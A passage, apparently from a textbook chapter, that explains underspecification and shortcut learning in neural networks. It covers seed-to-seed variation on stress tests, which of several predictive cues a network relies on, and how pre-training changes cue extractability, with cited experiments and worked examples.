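For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues use a simple protocol. They train the same model several times and change only the seed or another minor detail. They confirm that the runs have nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, then compare them on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to reveal which function a model has learned. They also check whether in-distribution accuracy predicts the stress-test scores, and whether chance errors on a small test set could explain the spread. New seeds reach only some of the models that the procedure could return, so a small spread does not rule out underspecification. (Training models to differ on purpose can reveal more.)

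In one case, the researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across runs. ObjectNet contains images of familiar kinds of objects in unusual settings and positions.

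| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Pixelation lowered accuracy by a similar amount in all the ResNet runs, 56 points on average, and changing the random seed typically shifted the result by only 2.4 points. That spread is still about 20 times as large as on ordinary images, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted ones.

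Models with similar scores can also disagree on individual inputs. Two ResNets with almost equal ObjectNet scores gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Part of the increase is due to lower accuracy on ObjectNet, since models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong labels.

The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. The smaller number of new images (287 against 3,712) probably does not explain this (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain most of those differences, but probably not the one for skin type IV (p = 0.03), which made up a fifth of the test images.

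For language, the researchers trained BERT, an early transformer language model, from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The 100 models' similarity ratings matched people's about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model could therefore rate similarity accurately without a strong gender association, and the strength of that association depended on the seed.

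The problem persists in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, using a different random seed each time. The runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, another collection of recordings. The best run on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice, although the audiobook differences were too small for that ranking to mean much.

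All six runs started from identical weights, so the initial weights could not have caused the difference. Most of the spread in the fairness measures that Ginjala and colleagues checked remained when they turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. The order of the data is therefore the most likely cause, but they did not rule out tiny differences in how the hardware adds numbers. More training data did not steadily reduce the spread, which grew by a factor of 1.37 on their main fairness measure between 100 and 460 hours of data.

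Seed variance also makes it harder to show that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulates comparisons of medical-imaging models whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. The difference between one run of each method then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Even with an unlimited test set, a 1-point lead leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the other method is better on average.

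### Two rules for forming a question

Stress-test scores show that runs differ, but not what each run has learned. The possible answers are much clearer in a task from linguistics, in which the model must turn a statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

Two rules for turning a statement into a question can fit the same training data. The word-order rule, or linear rule, moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "does" or "doesn't") to the front. The grammatical rule, or hierarchical rule, moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules produce the same questions throughout the training data, but they produce different ones for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does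 move?" On a test of such sentences, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained small transformers on this task with 50 seeds per data set. The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. These could have a clause in the middle of the main clause, such as "that doesn't sing" after "the unicorn", but they didn't show how to form the question. None of the 50 runs learned the grammatical rule when no copied statement had such a clause, but most did when every copied statement had one.

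With mixtures of the two kinds of sentence, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on one of the rules, while others swung between high and low test accuracy until training ended. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed steady throughout. Qin and colleagues measured the swings by the average change in test accuracy between consecutive saved models, which were 2,000 steps apart. A run that scored 90%, 20%, 80% and then 30% would have an average change of 60 points. The final score of such a run depends on when training stops.

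In these mixtures, every stable run ended near 0% or 100%. But a run can be stable without adopting either rule. When the copied sentences had fewer than five grammatical structures, the models used the grammatical rule on those structures and failed on others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably settled on a rule.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2026) repeated the task with 80 seeds per setting. When 10% of the rule-inducing sentences favored the grammatical rule, some runs scored about 0% and others 80% to 100%. Even when all of these sentences favored it, a few runs still learned the word-order rule. An average would hide this split between runs. If 60 runs scored 100% and 20 scored 0%, for example, the average would be 75% even though no run scored that.

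The larger models split more clearly than the smaller ones. Three-layer runs scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, while most six-layer runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss.

The same researchers found a similar split on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. In each of 80 runs, they reset the last attention layer and output layer of a small pre-trained model, then trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The loss on the training mixture showed no such split. This is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the training data included exam questions and the two groups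 differed mainly in whether they used the required format.

Training runs also fall into clusters in vision tasks. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to decide whether two shapes were identical, then tested them on very different kinds of objects. Four of five runs of their best transformer were almost perfect on the new objects, and the fifth was much worse. Their best convolutional network had two poor runs out of five. No other combination of model and training data showed this kind of split between runs.

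### Adding 100-digit numbers

A network can add short numbers perfectly without having learned the general rule for addition. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100. They wrote the digits in reverse order and labeled each one so that the model could match digits in the same place. All ten runs were perfect on the lengths used in training, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The best run solved more than 98% of the 100-digit sums.

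The random seed sets both a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The researchers separated these two effects by combining three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Both made a difference, although some initial weights did well with almost any order.

The scoring exaggerates the variation because one wrong digit makes a whole answer wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of digits right solves about 90% of 100-digit sums, while one that gets 99% right solves only about 37%. Excluding two runs that almost always failed, more than 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, so many of the runs were closer to the correct rule than their scores suggest. But scoring cannot explain all of the variation. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 runs per model size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs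 fell into two clusters even when the researchers measured performance with a continuous loss.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, making the model ten times larger did not noticeably reduce the variation, but size does seem to help in ordinary language modeling. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that seeds matter most where the training data provide the least information.

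### When accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

For many shifts, ordinary test scores are very useful for predicting accuracy on the new data, which limits how much the accuracy of equally accurate models can differ there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to transformers, and plotted each one's accuracy before and after a shift. They rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of Φ, the normal probability used earlier, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The points then often lay close to a straight line.

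| Trained on | Tested on | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a newly collected version of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | a newly collected version of the test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, with pre-training | new camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, from scratch | new camera locations | 0.536 |

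Changing the model's size, training time or amount of data moved models along the line rather than off it. The last row is an exception. The paper lists it among its precise trends, but the line leaves almost half the variation unexplained.

These results are compatible with the seed experiments, because R² depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Suppose scores after a shift have a standard deviation of 10 points along the line, and different seeds scatter them around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. The line then explains about 99% of the variation across all the models, but none of the variation among models that were equally accurate before the shift. D'Amour and colleagues looked only at models that were equally accurate before the shift.

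Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of the line. Two classes of points form round Gaussian clouds with centers at μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with weights θ predicts the class from the sign of θ·x, so its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this movement barely changes the accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's rescaled accuracy, θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), by about α/γ. If α/γ = 0.7, an accuracy of 95% falls to 88% and one of 80% falls to 72%.

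The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the classifier. The shift in the random features example is not, because someone chose it to harm one particular network. A shift can also move classifiers off the line by affecting some cues more than others. Suppose one classifier uses a cue that averages +10 in one class and −10 in the other, with standard deviation 5, and another uses a cue that averages +1 and −1, with standard deviation 0.5. Both are 97.7% accurate. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to each cue lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 97.5% and the second's to 81%.

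Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured how closely models' accuracy on the noisy images tracked their accuracy on the originals. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, R² was only 0.44. When the noise varied across directions in the same way as the images do, R² rose to 0.93.

The line failed most clearly on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Averaging over ten runs of each kind of model did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the only cause.

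*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training labels contain errors and inputs contain many irrelevant features, models with higher accuracy before a shift can have lower accuracy after it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that methods for predicting accuracy after a shift fail when the data contain cues that are strongly but unreliably linked to the label.

Researchers can check for such failures without labeling the new data by measuring how often pairs of networks agree, which requires only the networks' predictions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies before and after the shift follow a line, their agreement rates follow nearly the same line. When the accuracies before and after the shift are only weakly related, so are the agreement rates.

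### Does passing one test predict passing another?

An engineer might train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This helps with other shifts only if success on that test carries over to them. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (December 2025). They fine-tuned language models from two families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on seven other data sets for the same task.

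Better models tend to score higher on every test, so any two tests would look related. To correct for this, the researchers predicted each score from the model's in-distribution accuracy at the same point in training and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. They then correlated these differences between pairs of tests. Some pairs correlated positively in one model and negatively in another, and neither model size nor the choice of training set produced a clear pattern. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar data set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

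This study compares different points within training runs, with three runs per setting and at most 128 training examples, so it does not directly show how finished models with different seeds compare. D'Amour and colleagues made that comparison in their BERT experiments. Across 100 models fine-tuned for the same kind of task, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, except for some tests designed to measure the same thing. A seed that does well on one test may therefore not do well on the others.

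### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

The two gauges show what a theory can predict when the seed matters. If training starts from weights (u, v) instead of (0, 0), gradient descent changes only the part of the weights along (3, 1), and the output on the conflicting input (−3, 1) becomes

−0.8 − 0.6(u − 3v).

Suppose u and v are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The output then has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.95. About 80% of runs give a negative answer, following the gauge in feet, and 20% give a positive one, following the gauge in yards. On the input (30, 10), where the gauges agree, every run outputs 10.

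In this example, the bias determines the distribution of outcomes, but predicting a single run requires knowing the starting weights. Deep networks have no comparably simple formula, so a theory of their bias may only be able to predict how often each outcome occurs. It would also need to predict the shape of the distribution. The gauge model gives a single bell curve, but the question-formation runs formed two clusters, which a correct mean and standard deviation would not reveal.

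Testing such a forecast takes many runs. If 20% of runs learn the rarer rule, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five runs will learn it. With 80 runs, the measured share will typically be within about 5 points of the true one. Sometimes the data and the bias together nearly determine the outcome, as when all 50 of Qin and colleagues' runs failed to learn the grammatical rule. A theory can then reasonably be expected to predict a single outcome.

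## Which of several predictive cues will a network rely on?

The random seed sometimes determines which of two rules a network learns, but for other pairs of cues, nearly every run relies on the same one. In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits, and replacing the photograph did not change them.

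A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and here both halves had a predictivity of 100%. They differed in availability, which is how easily a network trained from scratch can pick up a cue from the raw input. If only the photographs still indicated the class in new data, the photograph would be the core cue and the digit a shortcut cue.

### Reading cues from an untrained network

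Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, estimated each cue's availability before training the network. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colors and passed them through convolutional networks with random weights. They then trained a linear classifier to decode each cue from the upper layers. Color was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

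After networks were trained on images in which two cues each determined the label, color was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less decodable cue harder to decode than it had been before, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly.

This evidence covers only two pairs of cues, and decoding a cue from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Another experiment directly measured how much a network relied on each cue. Its inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones containing an easy cue, which a single linear layer can compute, and a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two entries, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard cue had a predictivity of 0.9, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when the easy cue's predictivity was only 0.8. An optimal classifier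 would rely more on the hard cue, because it is right in 69% of the cases where the two conflict.

When the easy cue's predictivity was only 0.65, the network ended up relying more on the hard cue. But a decoder could already read the easy cue from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, and the network's reliance on it rose sharply early in training. This reliance then fell, though not to zero, as the network learned the hard cue.

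### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built data sets in which they could adjust a cue's predictivity and availability independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, a shortcut cue z_s and a core cue z_c. The cues are normal variables with means yμ_s and yμ_c and variance 1. The sign of a cue matches the label with probability Φ(μ), so a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. Within each class, the two cues have a correlation of 0.6.

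The network receives only a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the cue's amplification. It can stand for repetition as well as for large values, since a cue copied onto 400 pixels contributes a vector 20 times as long as the same cue in one pixel. The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes a cue's vector through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the input. With more layers, the cue is harder to recover.

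To measure what a trained network uses, the researchers test it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues. If ŷ is the predicted label, +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|.

A network's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core cue. Because both cues are noisy, even an optimal classifier may use the shortcut, so the shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, gives the optimal classifier.

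For predictivities of 90% and 85%, the optimal classifier predicts the class from the sign of 0.27z_s + 0.66z_c. On this grid, its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used the two cues equally would have a reliance of 0 and therefore a shortcut bias of 0.67.

### When the more available cue wins

The main experiments used eight-layer ReLU networks trained on 3,200 examples, and the core cue always had a predictivity of 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks favored whichever cue had the larger amplification. When the shortcut's amplification was large enough, they favored it even though it was less predictive. Networks also favored a lightly nested cue over a deeply nested one.

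The bias toward the shortcut grew with network depth on the same data, where the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the core cue's amplification. The bias was also larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in otherwise identical linear ones, and a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues then represented the two cues as the colors of a circle and a square and trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on the pictures. Enlarging the circle increased the network's bias towards it. When the circle had four times the relative area, the network relied more on its color than on the square's, even though the square's color was more predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

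Nobody can set availability so exactly in photographs. The researchers used pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and fixed the bird's predictivity at 99%. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. They concluded that the background is more available than the bird. By itself, this reasoning is circular because it infers availability from the preference that availability is supposed to explain.

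Changing the pictures directly gives better evidence. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background and removing the background's color all made networks rely more on the bird. But these changes may also remove information about the type of background, which would make the background less predictive too, a problem the artificial data don't have.

### Why available cues come first

The neural tangent kernel offers an explanation. Write the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs in a square table K. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs across the training examples that K merely rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern to all inputs. For the squared loss with a fixed kernel, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, recall, the error along each pattern after training time t is

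e^(−ηλt) × the initial error,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1. By the time the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its initial size, the error along the second is still at 63%.

In a linear model with two uncorrelated cues, amplifying a cue by 3 multiplies its eigenvalue by 9, so the model learns it nine times as fast. The number of examples matters as well. Lim and colleagues study a linear network on data that form round clusters, with most of the examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centers are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for cluster k is

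λ_k = S + π_k m_k²,

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its center from the origin and S is the average variance within clusters. Larger clusters therefore have larger eigenvalues, and the network learns the shortcut that they share first.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two influences in a simple rule for the start of training. If a shortcut of strength β_s agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, its model learns the shortcut faster than a core cue of strength β_c exactly when

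β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core cue at 95% agreement, but five times as strong at 60%.

Hermann and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. They measured how much the learned function changes when one cue's amplification changes. According to their Theorem 4, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would overtake a core cue with 90% once its amplification was 1.24 times the core cue's. The theorem assumes very little noise and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The derivatives of their sensitivity measure for the two cues first differ in the ninth, so the theorem shows which cue the network favors but gives little information about how strongly.

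### Why did scale decide the outcome for the two gauges?

The linear networks in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues had little shortcut bias, yet in the linear model of the two gauges, changing one gauge's unit changed the prediction. The results differ because the gauges always agreed in training, while the cues in the experiments vary separately, so the examples determine both weights. If someone amplifies one of these cues, its best-fitting weight shrinks by the same factor and the prediction stays the same.

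A single disagreement between the gauges would have been enough for the training data to determine which one to use. Suppose the gauge in yards once reads 2 when the object is one yard away, while the other gauge is correct. The only exact fit then gives no weight to the gauge in yards, whether the other one uses feet, inches or metres.

Theorem 3 of Hermann and colleagues might seem to contradict this account, since it declares linear networks unbiased even in the limit of very little noise, where the cues are almost perfectly correlated. But in that limit the linear kernel has a single relevant eigenfunction. Rescaling a cue can then change only the size of their predicted function, not its shape, so both sensitivities are zero. In terms of the cues, the function is proportional to

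α_s²μ_s z_s + α_c²μ_c z_c.

If the shortcut is as predictive as the core cue but amplified three times as much, it has nine times the influence, just as the gauge in feet had nine times the influence of the one in yards. The theorem's measure does not detect this preference, but a test with conflicting cues would.

Even when the data determine a linear model's weights, scale affects how quickly the model reaches them. At an amplification ratio of 64, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so stopping early can leave the model dependent on the shortcut.

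A penalty on large weights also makes the scale of the cues matter again. Suppose the target equals the core cue exactly, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and both cues have variance 1. The table shows how strongly the best linear model responds to each cue when we add a multiple of the squared weights to the mean squared error.

| Penalty multiplier | Shortcut's amplification | Response to core cue | Response to shortcut |
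|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The amplified shortcut needs only a small weight, so using it adds little to the penalty on weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a general version of this result. Given enough varied data to determine the weights, linear regression without a penalty learns, on average, no dependence on the shortcut, but adding a penalty generally creates one. They also show that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest in-distribution test error lies in a range where dependence on the shortcut still grows as the penalty increases. Tuning a model for in-distribution accuracy can therefore make it rely more on the shortcut.

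Their theorem on wide random features models helps explain why nonlinearity matters. The nonlinear part of the activation acts like a penalty, so these models behave like penalized linear regression even when the loss contains no penalty. In one example, tanh units acted like a penalty of about 0.05, and the model depended on the shortcut. With a nearly linear activation, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the dependence almost disappeared. The theorem requires the number of training examples to grow in proportion to the input dimension, and it does not cover networks that learn features.

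### Does the shortcut's influence last?

A network could learn a shortcut first and drop it later. In the cluster model of Lim and colleagues, some influence remains after training has converged. At the center of cluster k, the contribution of that cluster's eigenfunction to the output has size

π_k m_k² / (S + π_k m_k²).

Suppose two clusters are at distance 1 from the origin, one with 90% of the data and the other with 10%. If the variance S within the clusters is 1, the larger cluster contributes 0.47 and the smaller 0.09. If S is 0.01, they contribute 0.99 and 0.91, so the larger cluster's advantage almost disappears. The shortcut's lasting influence therefore depends on the variation within the clusters, although the network learns the shortcut faster whatever that variation is.

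This formula describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the training distribution. The larger cluster's advantage therefore comes partly from its predictivity, and it would not appear as bias in a comparison with an optimal linear model.

The experiments give mixed support. On handwritten digits whose color matched the label 95% of the time, a two-layer ReLU network's test predictions followed color more closely than digit shape early in training, but not later. Color still had some influence at the end, when the network was about 92% accurate on test digits with balanced colors, compared with more than 98% when trained on ordinary digits. On the bird pictures, a pre-trained network's predictions matched a "shortcut label" in about 83% of cases and the true label in about 82%. This is weak evidence because the researchers used the network's test predictions to define the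 shortcut label.

Lim and colleagues also report a case in which eigenvalues failed to predict which cue the network would rely on. They shrank the birds and trained a network from scratch. The background was less available than the true label, as measured by alignment with the top eigenvectors, but the network's final predictions followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, the more common class. This made the true label look more available than the background, which the network learned later.

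Outside the kernel regime, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can suppress a core cue. Their two-layer ReLU network trains on a stream of new examples whose label is the XOR of two inputs and usually agrees with a third. The weights on the third input grow exponentially fast. Once the shortcut fits most examples by a wide margin, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so little remains to drive learning of the XOR. Under the logistic loss, an example classified correctly by a margin of 5 contributes about 75 times less than it did at the start.

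If the share of conflicting examples shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the XOR if there were no shortcut. If the share stays constant, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the XOR and retains the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw a similar order on colored digits. The network learned color, the shortcut, quickly, and the digit became dominant later. Adding noise to the images strengthened the influence of color, and smaller training batches weakened it. How long a shortcut lasts therefore depends on the data and the training procedure as well as on which cue the network learns first.

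### Available to which network?

A cue's availability depends on more than the cue itself. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on cues made from parities. Using more input bits made a cue less available, and flipping some labels made it less predictive. Transformers performed better than fully connected networks with flipped labels but worse with long parities. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

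In another of Paren's tests, five short parities each predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, and a sixth, of up to 14 bits, always did. With 8,000 examples, both fully connected networks and transformers usually failed to use the perfect cue once it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

The choice of optimizer can also affect which cue a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a misleading pixel to images of digits and compared stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns different cues at more similar speeds. Gradient descent concentrated on the dominant cue, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but worse when the pixel was bright enough to dominate.

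## How does pre-training change which cue wins?

For a network that starts from random weights, a cue's availability depends on features of the raw input, such as how many pixels the cue covers. Engineers first pre-train most language systems on a large body of text, usually by having them predict missing or upcoming words, and then fine-tune them for a particular task. After pre-training, the inner layers represent many properties of language, so a cue that is hard to compute from the raw words may be easy to use. A cue's extractability is how easily a classifier can decode it from a pre-trained model.

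Researchers usually study what such a model represents with probes, small classifiers like the ones that decoded color and shape from image networks. A probe might learn to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence's subject is plural. The model's weights normally stay frozen while the probe is trained.

Probes suggest that pre-trained language models encode grammar well, yet the models often don't use it after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case that Tom McCoy and colleagues reported in 2019. After they fine-tuned BERT to predict whether one sentence implies another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Word overlap was a good but imperfect cue, since 90% of the training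 examples with this kind of overlap were labelled as implications. A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and that cue would have worked for the other 10% of the examples too.

Lovering and colleagues propose that two quantities determine which cue a fine-tuned model uses. One is the extractability of the core cue relative to the shortcut. The other is the share of training examples that contradict the shortcut by containing it without the core cue.

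### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of extractability. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a probe to predict it. On the lowest layer, probing was more accurate for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), because a large probe can memorize each word's tag.

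They therefore measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose a sender has the sentences and their labels, and a receiver has only the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Both people then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total is

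t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p,

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later labels.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600, and the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Cue | Probability after 100 labels | Probability after 400 labels | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.99 | 100 + 22 + 9 = 131 |
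| Hard | 0.60 | 0.90 | 100 + 221 + 91 = 412 |

Probes for both cues might reach the same accuracy with all 1,000 labels, but the hard cue takes three times as many bits because the probe learns it more slowly. In ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags.

Lovering and colleagues use the same code but let training change all of the model's weights, so their description length measures how quickly fine-tuning learns a cue when no other cue competes with it. They define relative extractability as the shortcut's description length divided by the core cue's. A value above 1 means the core cue is easier to learn.

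### A shortcut in lists of numbers

Their simplest experiment used a small LSTM with no pre-training, so strictly speaking it concerns availability rather than pre-training. Each input was a list of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. Each of the 200,000 training examples initially contained both cues or neither. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with ones that contradicted the shortcut.

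| Core cue | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| Some two neighboring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The shortcut's description length was about 0.4 on the same scale. When the core cue was the presence of a 1, the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the examples (200 lists) contradicted the shortcut. But when the core cue was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept following the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

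The two largest values are higher than the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels without compression. Probes trained on the small early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes, each of which added more than one bit to the total. These values show that the cues are hard, but the exact ratio between them means little.

### Twenty grammar tasks

Lovering and colleagues tested pre-trained models on 20 data sets for judging whether an English sentence is grammatical. In one, the core cue is whether "ever" appears in a suitable negative context, and the shortcut is whether the sentence contains a negative word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both cues. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains "not" but is ungrammatical, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Other shortcuts included the sentence's length, its tense and whether its nouns were singular.

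Each of the 20 data sets started with 2,000 examples. For each data set, the researchers found the smallest share of contradicting examples at which a model became almost perfect on the test set. They then calculated the rank correlation between this share and extractability across the data sets. A value of −1 would mean that the required share always fell as extractability rose.

| Model | Relative extractability | Shortcut's description length alone |
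|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with pre-trained word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

Models adopted the core cue when it was much easier to extract than the shortcut, even if no training example contradicted the shortcut. This roughly explains the puzzle about BERT. A probe can decode both grammar and word overlap, but fine-tuning will favor overlap if it is easier to extract, unless enough training examples contradict it.

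Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because the researchers measured the core cue's description length by training the model to tell contradicting examples from examples with both cues. A model has to learn the same distinction to stop relying on the shortcut, so a core cue that is slow to learn in one setting will be slow to learn in the other. The last column of the table is better evidence that the cues compete. The researchers measured the shortcut's description length only on sentences without the core cue, yet for BERT and RoBERTa it still predicted how much contradicting evidence the model needed.

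Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes a model to use a cue. Researchers could test whether it does by first training a model on a related task to make a cue more extractable, then checking whether the model needs fewer contradicting examples to use it.

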